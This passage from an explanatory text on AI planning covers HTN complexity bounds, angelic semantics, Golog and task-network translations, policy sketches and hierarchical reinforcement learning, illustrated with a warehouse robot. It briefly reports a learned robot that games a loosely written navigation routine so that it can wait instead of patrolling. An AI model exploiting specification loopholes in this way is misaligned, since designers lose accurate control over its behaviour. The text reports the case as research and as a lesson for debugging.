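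If a problem has a solution, it has one with at most kᶜ(2ᶠ + 1) actions, so a planner can in principle check every plan up to that length. For one box, with one compound task, five tasks in the largest method and ten facts, the limit is 5 × 1,025 = 5,125 actions, which is very loose for a task that takes five. Geier and Bercher show that exponential memory is enough to decide whether a solution exists, but they didn't try to find the tightest bound.

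Letting the planner add missing actions directly gives it more freedom, yet makes the planning problem easier. The problem was undecidable because of deep recursion, which the planner no longer needs once it can add those actions.

### Committing to a compound task before refining it

The standard definition gives compound tasks no preconditions or effects, as *ChatHTN* (2025) notes, so the planner can't determine what a task like "deliver b1" achieves without breaking it into subtasks. This makes it hard to settle on "deliver b1, then deliver b2" first and work out the details later, which would make a long plan much easier to find.

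Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007), in *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions*, describe a compound task by its reachable set, the set of states that the agent can reach with at least one refinement, meaning one way of breaking the task down into actions. They call this semantics angelic because the agent chooses the refinement. For two tasks in a row, the planner takes every state the first can reach, finds the states the second can reach from each, and combines the results. If the combined set contains a goal state, at least one refinement of the sequence reaches it.

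Suppose the robot has to deliver boxes b1 and b2 intact and there is one sheet of wrapping. Box b1 is sturdy enough to survive a drop unwrapped, but b2 is not.

| After | States the robot can reach |
| --- | --- |
| the start | one sheet, nothing broken |
| deliver(b1) | one sheet, nothing broken (plain); no sheets, nothing broken (wrapped) |
| deliver(b2) | no sheets, nothing broken; one sheet, b2 broken; no sheets, b2 broken |

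The last row contains a state with nothing broken, so some refinement of the two deliveries is guaranteed to work. The planner can commit to both deliveries before choosing a method for either. It then works backwards. Both boxes can arrive intact only if a sheet is left after the first delivery, so "one sheet, nothing broken" becomes the goal for deliver(b1), and only the plain method reaches it. Golog's separate Σ searches could fail here, but the planner succeeds because its reachable sets carry the number of sheets left from one delivery to the next.

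If b1 were also fragile, something would be broken in every state in the last row. The planner could then reject the pair of deliveries without trying any combination of methods.

Exact reachable sets are often too complicated to write down, so Marthi and colleagues approximate them with an optimistic set, which contains every reachable state and perhaps some others, and a pessimistic set, which contains only reachable states but may miss some. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the planner discards the high-level plan and all its refinements. If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, the planner commits to the plan. Otherwise it refines one of the tasks and checks the sets again. With two fragile boxes, if the optimistic description ignored the number of sheets, the planner could not reject the plan at the top level and would have to look at the methods to find the problem.

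These guarantees depend on the descriptions being correct, and only the agent's own choices may count as angelic. If b2 might break, a state where it survives by luck doesn't count as reachable.

*Angelic Hierarchical Planning* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2008) adds costs to the descriptions, so that a planner can also prove that one high-level plan has a lower cost than another. Wolfe's thesis, *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, combines this with ignoring facts that don't matter to the task, and reports an algorithm that is exponentially faster than earlier ones. The algorithm finds the best plans that the methods allow, so if their author has deleted the plain method, the best plan still wraps every sturdy box.

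### Translating task networks into Golog

A method looks a lot like a branch of a Golog procedure, and Gabaldon, in *Programming Hierarchical Task Networks in the Situation Calculus*, turns this into a systematic translation. When every method is totally ordered, each compound task becomes a procedure that chooses between its methods:

```
proc deliver(b)
    π x. [ BoxAt(b, x)? ; move(x) ; pickup(b) ; wrap(b) ; move(s0) ; drop(b) ]
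  | π x. [ BoxAt(b, x)? ; move(x) ; pickup(b) ; move(s0) ; drop(b) ]
end
```

This permits the same action sequences as the earlier Golog version, which had the choice in the middle. Gabaldon's general theorem is that a sequence of actions solves the task network exactly when the axioms imply that it is a complete execution of the translated program.

Partially ordered methods need ConGolog because the planner may interleave their subtasks. The translated program runs a method's subtasks concurrently and makes each one wait for those that must come before it. To track this, the translation gives each task a fluent that becomes true when the task has finished. For example, wrap(b) waits until pickup(b) has finished.

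As printed, these fluents identify a task only by its name and arguments, and they never become false again, which seems to cause trouble when an action repeats. Once the robot has delivered b1, "move(s0) has finished" stays true. During the second delivery, the robot therefore no longer has to go home before drop(b2). It could wrap b2, drop it on s2 and then go home without it, which the task network doesn't allow. Giving each occurrence of a task its own label, as Geier and Bercher do, would fix this.

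Gabaldon acknowledges that the ConGolog version also departs from Erol and colleagues' definition, in which a condition on a task must hold immediately before the task starts. In the ConGolog version, another process can act between the test and the task and make the condition false. Gabaldon accepts this looser reading, arguing that the strict one makes sense only for primitive tasks, where the author can put the condition in the action's precondition instead. The same problem can arise in a planner that checks a method's precondition and then works on another task before carrying out the method. The title of *But It Was True When I Checked* refers to this problem.

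Much of Golog also translates into hierarchical task networks, at least with a finite set of objects and a known initial state. A choice becomes a compound task with two methods. A test becomes an action with a precondition and no effects. An iteration becomes a compound task with one method that stops and another that runs the body once and then repeats the task. ConGolog's priorities and interrupts have no direct counterpart in Geier and Bercher's networks.

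Whether a ConGolog program or a task network is easier to write depends on the task. To move a block from one stack to another, a robot has to clear two blocks in either order, then unstack and restack one of them. Gabaldon writes this in three short lines of ConGolog, while the automatic translation of the equivalent method needs several extra fluents and actions. When the partial order is complicated, writing the network and translating it into ConGolog may be easier.

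Translating a task network into Golog also lets it use Golog's existing features. Gabaldon translated a network for moving packages by lorry and plane, and ran it online with three delivery requests arriving one at a time during execution. The program began work on the second package before it had recorded the first as delivered. An ordinary HTN planner would have needed all three requests in its initial task network.

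## How much does written structure ease the search?

Written structure can make planning much faster, but some kinds make it harder. In the worst case, adding a task network turns a decidable planning problem into an undecidable one, which no algorithm can solve in general.

### Why task network planning can be undecidable

In classical planning, every action has one outcome, the initial state is given, and any sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a solution. A shortest solution never returns to an earlier state, because that loop could be cut out, so with f facts it has fewer than 2ᶠ actions. A planner can in principle check every sequence up to that length, so the problem is decidable, meaning that the search always ends with a correct yes or no on whether a solution exists.

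A task network planner can't cut out loops like this. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, give the example of a round trip to New York. The traveller ends up where they started, so a planner that only had to reach the final state would leave out the trip. If the trip is a task, the plan must include it. A solution may therefore pass through the same state any number of times, so the number of states doesn't limit its length.

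By trying longer and longer decompositions, the planner can eventually find a solution if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end. Erol and colleagues prove that whether a solution exists remains undecidable even if every method has at most two subtasks and fixes their order, because the initial network can still leave two compound tasks unordered.

### Restrictions on recursion and order

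An author can make the problem decidable by restricting the order of tasks or by restricting recursion, where a compound task reappears in its own decomposition. (Task insertion also makes it decidable, but gives up some of the author's control.) Three restrictions on recursion are common:

- In an acyclic problem, no compound task can reappear in its own decomposition.
- In a regular problem, the initial network and every method contain at most one compound task, which comes after all the other tasks.
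- In a tail-recursive problem, it is possible to rank the compound tasks so that every compound subtask in a method ranks below the task that the method replaces. The only exception is a subtask that comes after all the others, which may have the same rank.

*Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) establishes the exact difficulty of most combinations. The table lists problems without variables from easiest to hardest. The results for regular problems, the undecidable case and networks without compound tasks come from Erol and colleagues.

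| Recursion | Order of tasks | Deciding whether a solution exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no compound tasks | total | polynomial time |
| no compound tasks | partial | NP-complete |
| acyclic | total | PSPACE-complete |
| regular | total or partial | PSPACE-complete |
| tail-recursive | total | PSPACE-complete |
| unrestricted | total | EXPTIME-complete |
| acyclic | partial | NEXPTIME-complete |
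| tail-recursive | partial | EXPSPACE-complete |
| unrestricted | partial | undecidable |

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. For NP problems, a proposed answer is quick to check but may be slow to find. PSPACE problems can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. EXPTIME allows exponential time, EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and NEXPTIME allows exponential time on an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly.

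Tail recursion helps because it limits how many tasks a planner has to store. Suppose the initial network has k tasks, the largest method has r, and the ranking has h levels. A planner that works in execution order, as SHOP2 does, never has more than k + r × h tasks left if the tasks are totally ordered, or k × rʰ if they are partially ordered. With k = 3, r = 5 and h = 4, these limits are 23 and 1,875. In both cases there are finitely many combinations of a state and a list of remaining tasks, so the search must end.

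With a total order and unrestricted recursion, the list of tasks can grow without limit. But the agent finishes each compound task before starting the next, so the planner can consider each one separately. It fills in a table that shows, for each compound task and each pair of states, whether the task can lead from the first state to the second. With c compound tasks and f facts, the table has c × 4ᶠ entries.

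Acyclic problems can still have very long solutions. If task 1 consists of two copies of an action, task 2 of two copies of task 1, and so on, then task 20 requires more than a million actions.

Variables usually make the problem exponentially harder. Alford and colleagues found that the person writing the methods can often avoid some of this added difficulty by not naming specific objects in the methods' tasks. The warehouse methods do name one, in move(s0), but a separate action called "move home" could replace it.

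Planning with regular task networks is PSPACE-complete, exactly as hard as classical planning. Erol and colleagues show how to write any classical problem as a regular network, using a single compound task that means "either do any action and repeat, or stop". A hierarchy therefore doesn't make a problem easier by itself.

### Small changes that make a large difference

Two recent papers show how sensitive these results are to small changes in the rules. *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks* (Zhang and Bercher, 2025) studies networks with only one compound task, a loop with exactly two methods. One method deletes the loop, and the other replaces it with a fixed network of actions and another copy of the loop.

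The difficulty depends on where the loop must come relative to the actions:

| Position of the loop | With a goal for the final state | Without a goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| after all the actions, in the initial network and the method | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| after all the actions in the method, anywhere in the initial network | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| anywhere | Ackermann-complete | Ackermann-complete |

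(If there is no goal and the initial network contains only the loop, the problem is trivial, because the planner can do nothing.)

Ackermann-complete problems are decidable only in theory, because the time they need can grow like the Ackermann function, which outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials. The last row builds on a 2024 result by Dekker and Behnke, who showed that task network planning is Ackermann-complete when every network has at most one compound task, when no compound task has to come before another task, and when no compound task has to come after another task.

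The proof for the top row shows how such a rigid loop can imitate classical planning. The repeated network contains every action in the domain, and the planner has to execute all of them in each round. It executes its chosen action first, and then has to execute the others without a lasting change to the state. The network therefore includes a "remover" for each fact, which works only when the fact is true. The planner uses the removers of all the true facts, which empties the state. It then executes the other actions, makes every fact true, and uses the remaining removers. These delete the facts that were false after the chosen action, which restores the state that action produced.

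*Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems* (Tang and Bercher, 2026) varies the definition of a regular problem. Every method still has at most one compound task, but the variants differ in where that task is placed and whether the initial network must follow the same rule.

| Position of the compound task in each method | Initial network follows the rule | Any initial network |
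| --- | --- | --- |
| last | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| first | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| first in some methods, last in others | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Either change is harmless alone, but together they make the problem undecidable. The gate patrol is an example of the mixed rule:

```
patrol  →  open ; rest
patrol  →  open ; close
rest    →  patrol ; close
```

With one patrol, the planner can work forwards from the initial state through the "open" actions and backwards from the goal through the "close" actions until the two meet. With two patrols side by side, it can't split the plan this way, because actions from one patrol may come between those of the other. This pair is easy to plan for, but it belongs to a class of problems for which no algorithm can always decide whether a plan exists. The class remains undecidable even if the initial network has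 just two unordered compound tasks and no method adds more than one action.

Tail-recursive problems behave similarly. They remain EXPSPACE-complete if the exception applies to the first subtask instead of the last. They become undecidable if each method can use either version, or if a single action may follow the last compound task.

Tang and Bercher also found that researchers had been using "regular" in two senses. In their text, Erol and colleagues let the compound task come anywhere, as long as its order relative to every other task is fixed, but in their table of results they require it to come last. Later papers used the table's version. Both versions are PSPACE-complete.

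Some cases are much easier. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for one class of networks without compound tasks. These algorithms check a given plan, decide whether an executable plan exists, and decide whether the agent can reach a given state.

### The effect of guidance in an experiment

Worst-case results describe the hardest problem in a class, and an author's own problem may be far easier. De Giacomo and colleagues measured the effect of guidance directly, using the three forms of program from the introduction: any actions until the goal holds, reusable subtasks in any order, and subtasks in a fixed order. They tested each form in the warehouse, Blocksworld (the tower of blocks and the unreliable grip) and a dishwasher domain. In their version of this domain, the robot collects dishes from several rooms and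 brings them to the kitchen. Unloading a dirty dish may fail, so the robot may have to wash it first.

They ran their tool three times on each problem, on a laptop processor with 16 GB of memory, and averaged the times. Each problem had a limit of 600 seconds. Here are the largest problems that the tool solved:

| Domain | Any actions | Reusable subtasks | Fixed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | about 8 blocks | about 8 blocks | 11 blocks |
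| Warehouse | 7 shelves | 21 shelves | 29 shelves, with no timeout |
| Dishwasher, 9 rooms | 6–7 dishes | 6–7 dishes | more than 30 dishes |

A fixed order helped in all three domains, while reusable subtasks made a clear difference only in the warehouse. But a fixed order also leaves the computer the least to do. In the warehouse, the computer only has to decide whether to wrap each box.

Written structure probably helped little in Blocksworld because a tower already determines most of the order in which blocks can be moved. Only the top block is free, so a program that offers a choice of blocks usually has one usable option.

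The baseline, a synthesiser for LDLf, worked from translations of the same programs and used the same software to solve the resulting games. The two approaches performed about equally on programs that allowed any actions. In the warehouse, Golog with reusable subtasks did better than LDLf with a fixed order. The Golog graph includes action preconditions, so it can rule out impossible behaviour early.

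More detailed programs had larger graphs but took less time to solve. A program that allows any actions has a tiny graph, but in the game each of its nodes combines with almost every state of the world, while each node of a detailed program combines with few.

We can see this by counting the arrangements of the robot and six boxes that each program can reach, leaving out wrapping, damage and dead ends:

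| Program | Nodes in the Golog graph | Reachable arrangements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| any actions | 3 | 1,529,437 |
| reusable subtasks | 27 | 640 |
| fixed order | 32 | 25 |

De Giacomo and colleagues measured the node counts, and the arrangements follow from the delivery subtask. Solving time needn't be proportional to these counts, because the tool uses compact diagrams that represent many states at once. But the counts show why adding 29 nodes to the graph can make the game much smaller.

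### Giving a Golog program to a classical planner

In *Exploiting Procedural Domain Control Knowledge in State-of-the-Art Planners*, Baier, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) say that most planners that used hand-written guidance did little more than a blind depth-first search of the options the guidance left open. General-purpose planners had better search methods but couldn't take a program as input. Baier and colleagues therefore translate the program into PDDL, the standard input language for planners.

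The translation adds a fact that records the current place in the program. Each action is possible only at the places where the program allows it, and it moves the program to the next place. Tests become extra actions that change nothing except the place. For the single delivery used earlier, the translation works roughly like this:

| Action | Also requires | Also changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pickup(b1) | place 0 | moves to place 1 |
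| skip wrapping (new) | place 1 | moves to place 2 |
| wrap(b1) | place 1 | moves to place 2 |
| drop(b1) | place 2 | moves to place 3 |
| check (new) | place 3, and b1 intact | moves to place 4 |

The goal now includes being at place 4. Any plan that achieves this goal must follow the program, even though the planner has no separate representation of the program.

A choice of object, such as "pick a box b", needs two more kinds of fact, one recording whether b has a value yet and the other recording what it is. The first action that uses b sets its value, and later actions must use the same box until the program releases b.

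The translation takes polynomial time. It covers loops, conditions and both kinds of choice, but not procedures, and every action must have a single outcome.

Baier and colleagues tested the method on three domains from the fifth International Planning Competition. They report that programs can speed up a heuristic planner significantly, but good performance sometimes depended on heuristics designed for the translated problems. One difficulty is that many heuristics are computed as if facts never become false. In the table above, the program would then seem to be at place 0 and place 1 at once, so the estimate would no longer reflect the order written in the program.

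### Planning competitions

How much hand-written knowledge appears to help also depends on the planner it is compared with. In *Control Knowledge in Planning*, Huang, Selman and Kautz (1999) noted that Graphplan and Satplan were outperforming older general-purpose planners without using any domain-specific knowledge. They contrasted these with TLPlan, a powerful planner that uses such knowledge.

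The 2002 International Planning Competition had a separate category for planners with hand-written knowledge. SHOP2 solved 899 of the 904 problems it attempted, and TLPlan solved all 894 of its problems. The fully automatic planners each solved a smaller share.

The comparison was uneven. Teams in the hand-written category could study each domain and write guidance for it, and the solving times didn't include that work. The planners also attempted different sets of problems, including larger ones meant for the hand-written category. The results show that people could write very effective guidance for these domains, but not how much time it saved once the work of writing it is counted.

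The competitions of 2020 and 2023 had tracks for hierarchical planners, in which every entrant received the same tasks and methods. This makes comparisons between the planners fairer, but the results don't isolate what the methods contributed, because every entrant had them. Removing the methods would also change the problem, since they determine which plans count as solutions.

HyperTensioN won the 2020 track for totally ordered problems with a depth-first search that used no heuristic. Before searching, it moved preconditions from subtasks up to their methods where possible, so it could reject unsuitable methods sooner. Its success suggests that the methods in those domains provided much of the search guidance. In 2023, planners from the PANDA family did well on totally ordered problems by combining heuristics with a check for methods that could only lead to dead ends, so good search evidently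 still matters when the methods are good.

### Policy sketches and width

An author can also describe progress without saying which actions produce it. *General Policies, Representations, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2021) proposes policy sketches, which contain rules where a program sketch has holes. Each rule describes a change the planner should bring about next. The planner searches for the nearest state that satisfies a rule, moves there, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

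Suppose that nothing in the warehouse can break, so the robot only has to bring the boxes home. Let n be the number of boxes that it hasn't yet put down at the home shelf. A sketch could have a single rule:

```
if n > 0:  make n smaller
```

A more detailed sketch has two:

```
if the hand is empty and n > 0:    hold a box, without changing n
if the robot is holding a box:     empty the hand and make n smaller
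```

The difficulty of each subproblem depends on its width, a measure that Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced in 2012. It is based on a breadth-first search that discards a state unless it contains a new combination of at most k facts. Roughly, a problem's width is the smallest k for which this search is guaranteed to find a shortest solution.

With k = 1, the search can find a way to pick up a box, because moving to the box's shelf and picking up the box each make a new fact true. But it discards the state in which the robot has brought the box home, because "the robot is at home" and "the robot holds b1" have each been true before. Only the combination is new, so the single-rule sketch has width 2. The two-rule sketch starts a new search after the robot picks up a box, so being at home counts as new again and the width is 1.

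With ten boxes, 132 facts describe where things are and what the robot holds. A search with k = 1 keeps at most 132 new states, and one with k = 2 keeps at most 8,646. The complete problem has about 545 billion states. Without a sketch, the problem's width grows with the number of boxes, because the search has to keep track of every box already at home.

Bonet and Geffner prove that the planner solves every problem in the domain in polynomial time if the sketch can't loop, its subproblems have bounded width, and quantities such as n are quick to compute. The same two rules work for a warehouse of any size, whereas a fixed-order program has to list the boxes.

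### What the savings cost

De Giacomo and colleagues' timings exclude the time spent writing the program. That time matters less when the author can reuse the knowledge on many problems. Methods and policy sketches usually apply to a whole domain, but a fixed order may suit only one delivery round. An author who has to work out a good order by hand has also done part of the planning.

Mistaken guidance can be worse than none. Suppose boxes can break after all, but the sketch still counts a box as delivered once the robot has put it down at home, broken or not. The shortest way to reduce n is to skip the wrapping, so the planner breaks every box. A classical planner with the goal "every box is home and unbroken" would have wrapped them.

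Guidance can also rule out better plans. Baier and colleagues illustrate their approach with a program for delivering packages by lorry. At each stop, the program unloads everything, delivers any package that has reached its destination, and reloads the rest while there is space. It is easy to write and removes many choices, but a package that passes through three towns on the way has to be unloaded and reloaded three times. The program excludes the plan that leaves the package on the lorry, which would save six actions.

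Sometimes the author wants to exclude a plan. In an example from Erol and colleagues, an agent without a driving licence needs to get to New York. It could learn to drive, get a licence and then drive there, but the author may find this plan unacceptable. A method that allows driving only if the agent already has a licence excludes that plan.

If the guidance excludes too much, the task becomes unrealisable. For example, a reasonable-looking Blocksworld program might allow only one attempt to grip each block, and because that attempt can fail, no strategy can guarantee success. The synthesiser then reports that no strategy exists, so the author knows to look for a mistake. But if the guidance only excludes a better plan, the synthesiser returns a worse one that still meets the specification, and the author may never notice.

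## Can the open choices be learned from reward?

An agent can also learn to settle its open choices by trial and error, without an action theory. In this approach, called reinforcement learning, the author replaces the specification with a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, which is negative if the action was undesirable. Unlike an all-or-nothing guarantee, rewards can express degrees of success.

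### Combining the program with the world

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. A policy gives an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. If a task can go on forever, a discount factor γ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

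To add a partial program, we pair each state of the world with a position in the program and call the pair a joint state. The position includes the program's memory and any unfinished subroutine calls. The section on uncertain outcomes used the same pairing for games in which an adversary picked the outcomes, whereas here the outcomes have probabilities.

In most joint states, the program dictates the next action. Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* shows that we can remove these states and keep only the choice points. The agent may take many actions between choice points, so the result is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. The best policy for this process is also the best policy the program allows in the original world. Russell (2012) traces this theorem to work by Forestier and Varaiya in 1978.

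For example, the game for delivering one box had six positions, but the agent had a choice in only one, where it held the unwrapped box. The learner therefore only had to compare the value of wrapping with the value of skipping.

### Updating a value at each choice point

The agent stores a value Q(ω, u) for each joint state ω at a choice point and each option u available there. This is its estimate of the total reward it will receive if it picks u now and chooses well afterwards. While the program runs between choice points, the agent adds up the rewards in R and keeps track of the discount in G:

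```
after each action with reward r:
    R ← R + G × r
    G ← G × γ

on reaching the next choice point ω′:
    Q(ω, u) ← (1 − α) × Q(ω, u)  +  α × [ R + G × (best value of Q at ω′) ]
    R ← 0,  G ← 1
```

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Parr and Russell prove that the estimates converge to values that give the best choice at every choice point if the agent keeps trying all the options and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The agent does not need to construct the reduced decision problem or know its probabilities.

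### Wrapping as a cost and as a rule

Suppose that wrapping a box costs 2, a broken box costs 30, and everything else is free. The last action of each delivery ends the run, so there is no later value to add. If α is 0.1 and the estimate for skipping starts at 0, one broken box moves it to −3, and an intact one after that moves it to −2.7. With many deliveries and a shrinking α, it settles at the true average:

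| Chance that an unwrapped box breaks | Value of wrapping | Value of skipping | The learner's choice | A program with no option to skip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −2 | −3 | wrap | wrap |
| 5% | −2 | −1.5 | skip | wrap |

The robot learns to wrap if the chance of breakage is above one in fifteen. If the author deletes the option to skip wrapping, the robot always wraps, even if the chance is one in a thousand.

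Raising the penalty wouldn't have the same effect as the constraint, which applies regardless of the penalty or the learner's estimates. If the author raised the penalty for a broken box from 30 to 50, the learner would wrap at a 5% chance of breakage, because the expected loss from skipping is 2.5. But at 3% the expected loss is only 1.5, so the learner would skip again. For any finite penalty, skipping is worthwhile if the chance of breakage is low enough.

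Forbidding the robot to skip wrapping also prevents the breakages needed to learn that skipping is a bad idea. A robot that can skip has to learn this by dropping unwrapped boxes. If the true breakage rate is 10%, it needs about 320 such drops before its estimate is two standard errors above the break-even rate, and about 32 boxes will break.

The constraint wastes nothing at 10%, but at 5% it wastes an average of 0.5 per box. For a thousand boxes at 5%, wrapping costs 2,000 and skipping it costs about 1,500, including the 50 breakages. The robot will never discover this waste because it never drops an unwrapped box.

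### Hierarchies of abstract machines

Parr and Russell write their partial programs as hierarchies of abstract machines, or HAMs. Each machine has a finite number of states of four kinds. An action state performs an action, a call state runs another machine as a subroutine, a choice state leaves the next step open, and a stop state returns control to the caller. For example, a machine that repeats "choose right or down" rules out every policy that ever goes up or left.

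They tested the idea on a maze of corridors with about 3,600 states. The agent can move in four directions, but one move in five slips sideways. Their program has three levels. The top level chooses a corridor, the middle level chooses how to deal with each obstacle in it, and the bottom level carries out that choice. The agent can either back away from an obstacle and go round it, or follow its edge. Backing away always works in this maze but can waste time, while following the edge is quicker but fails if the obstacle curves inwards. The agent learns when each is better, so the programmer doesn't have to work it out.

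The program made learning much faster. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every state, needed 9,000,000 iterations to do as well as the HAM learner did after 270,000. Even after 20,000,000 it had not matched the HAM learner's later performance. When Parr and Russell instead had the computer calculate a policy from the maze's known probabilities, it took 185 seconds with the program and 4,544 without. Combining the program with the maze took another 866 seconds, but the total was still less than a quarter of the time needed without the program. However, the faster calculation found only the best policy that the program allowed, while the slower one found the best policy overall. Parr and Russell acknowledge that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put into the program.

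### Programmable agents and ALisp

HAMs are tedious to write. They have no parameters, so a robot that crosses similar rooms in different directions needs a separate machine for each direction. If the robot has to clean its camera whenever the lens gets dirty, the author must insert a check for dirt after every state of every machine. In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell added parameters, memory variables, interrupts and aborts (interrupts that don't resume the original activity) to HAMs.

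Their test robot delivers mail, patrols four places where extra rewards sometimes appear, and must keep its battery charged and its lens clean. The program needs 9 machines in the extended language and 63 as a plain HAM. The two versions reduce the learning problem by the same amount. The world has 38,400 states, but the program reaches only 7,816 choice points, and the learner estimates 15,800 values instead of 307,200.

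The robot also learned to wait in the mail room when there was no mail, although Andre and Russell had assumed it would patrol. Late deliveries were penalised so heavily that it earned more reward by waiting. The program made it call a navigation routine with a patrol point as the destination, but that routine left the route open and didn't require the robot to arrive, so the robot learned to use it to stay where it was. When Andre and Russell tightened the program to prevent this, the robot patrolled but earned less reward.

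The learner is therefore bound by a subroutine's steps, not by its name, which in this case was "Nav". Andre and Russell suggest treating such surprises as part of debugging, in which the designer examines what the agent has learned and adjusts the program. This works if someone notices the surprise and the behaviour does no harm in the meantime.

ALisp goes further by adding open choices to Lisp, a general-purpose programming language, so that authors can also use recursion and complex data structures. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, illustrate it with a taxi. In outline, the program is:

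```
serve:
    choose a waiting passenger p
    go to p's location ; pick up p
    go to p's destination ; drop off p

go to x:
    repeat until the taxi is at x:
        choose north, south, east or west
```

The agent learns which passenger to serve and which way to drive. It can't drive around with an empty taxi looking for a better place to wait, because the program has no such option.

### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

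A completion is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest expected total reward of all policies consistent with the program. The learners described so far are designed to find such a completion. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) describes MAXQ, which is designed for recursive optimality instead. In a recursively optimal completion, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls, without regard to what happens after the subtask finishes.

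Suppose the warehouse robot has to deliver b1 and then b2 with one sheet of wrapping. The costs are the same as before. If unwrapped, b1 breaks 10% of the time and b2 breaks 90% of the time.

| | deliver(b1) | deliver(b2) | Total expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recursively optimal | wrap: 2 | no sheet left, so skip: 27 | 29 |
| Hierarchically optimal | skip: 3 | wrap: 2 | 5 |

Wrapping is better for the first delivery considered alone, but it uses up the sheet that b2 needs much more. The program allows both completions, and which one is optimal depends on whether we judge the first delivery alone or also count the effect on b2.

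The author can get the better result from MAXQ by adding a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that the learner uses only to judge how well a subtask ended. If the first delivery receives a pseudo-reward of 25 for leaving a sheet behind, the learner will skip. The right number is 25 because having a sheet reduces the expected loss on b2 from 27 to 2, but an author who can calculate that has already solved much of the problem.

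Dietterich gives an example with two rooms joined by two doors. The upper door leads to a square 2 moves from the goal, and the lower door to one 6 moves away. A robot that has learned only to leave the first room as fast as possible takes the nearer door. If it starts 4 moves from the upper exit and 2 from the lower, it needs 8 moves to reach the goal instead of 6. Pseudo-rewards of −2 and −6 for the upper and lower exits would correct this.

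He also warns that subtasks are easy to define badly. If the second room's subtask counts leaving the room as success, the robot may walk back into the first room, leave it again, and repeat this forever.

In return, a subtask that ignores its context can be learned once and reused anywhere. It can also ignore many facts about the world. A taxi driving to a given corner can take the same route whether or not it has a passenger, so the learner doesn't need separate values for the two cases.

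### What the taxi experiments found

Dietterich's taxi moves on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked locations. One passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to another, or sometimes to the same one. There are 500 states, from 25 taxi squares, 5 passenger positions (the four locations or the taxi) and 4 destinations. Each action gives a reward of -1, an illegal pick-up or drop-off adds a further -10, and a successful delivery adds +20.

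Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, whose destination is seven moves away from there. The trip takes ten actions, so its total value is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this value in pieces that belong to different levels of the program:

| Piece | Value |
| --- | --- |
| the next move | −1 |
| the rest of the drive to the passenger | 0 |
| the rest of "get the passenger", which is the pick-up | −1 |
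| the rest of the whole task, which is the delivery | 12 |

Each piece depends on fewer facts than the total does. For example, the cost of driving to the passenger doesn't depend on the passenger's destination. Dietterich reports that MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when each subtask ignored the facts irrelevant to it. Otherwise, it did no better than the HAM learner and sometimes did worse. Much of its advantage therefore came from ignoring these facts rather than from the hierarchy alone.

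The difficulty for hierarchical optimality is that the agent also has to consider what happens after the current subroutine ends. Marthi and colleagues split the value of a choice into three parts:

Q = Qr + Qc + Qe

Qr is the expected reward while the agent carries out the choice, Qc is the expected reward from then until the subroutine ends, and Qe is the expected reward after that. For a taxi deciding whether to turn north, Qe includes the fares of all its future passengers, so it can depend on almost every fact about the world. MAXQ leaves Qe out of the subtask's decision unless the programmer supplies a substitute as a pseudo-reward.

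In Marthi and colleagues' method, the agent learns how likely the subroutine is to end in each possible state and gets the value of those states from the calling routine, so it doesn't have to learn Qe directly. Often even this is unnecessary. The navigation routine, for example, always ends with the taxi at its destination, so turning north instead of east can't change Qe, and the agent can ignore Qe. Qe does matter if the taxi has limited fuel, because the route affects how much fuel is left.

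The experiment compared three learners in a 6-by-6 world with two waiting passengers and 15,552 states. Passengers paid different amounts, and after most deliveries the program continued with new passengers. The recursively optimal learner learned a slightly worse policy than the other two. It too often accepted high-paying passengers going somewhere remote, because it didn't account for being stranded there afterwards. The new method learned slightly faster than an earlier one that estimated Qe directly.

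The loss from recursive optimality was small here but nearly sixfold in the warehouse example. The loss depends on how much one subtask's ending affects the next. *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) also reports that agents can ignore irrelevant facts without giving up hierarchical optimality. In two versions of the taxi task, this led to faster learning and better policies, and the agents could reuse skills from one version in the other.

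### Calculating the choices from known probabilities

If the programmer knows the probabilities of each action's outcomes, the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error. *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues, 2000) introduced DTGolog, a decision-theoretic version of Golog that adds probabilities and rewards to the action theory. Its interpreter considers every outcome of each uncertain action and weights the outcome's value by its probability. At each choice point, it keeps the option with the highest expected value. This produces a new program with no open choices, which senses the outcome of each uncertain action and branches accordingly.

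With a 10% chance of breakage, the interpreter would calculate −3 for skipping and −2 for wrapping, so the robot would wrap from the first delivery without having to break any boxes to learn this. But if the true rate is 5%, the robot will keep wrapping until someone corrects the model, whereas a learner that can still try both options would eventually stop wrapping.

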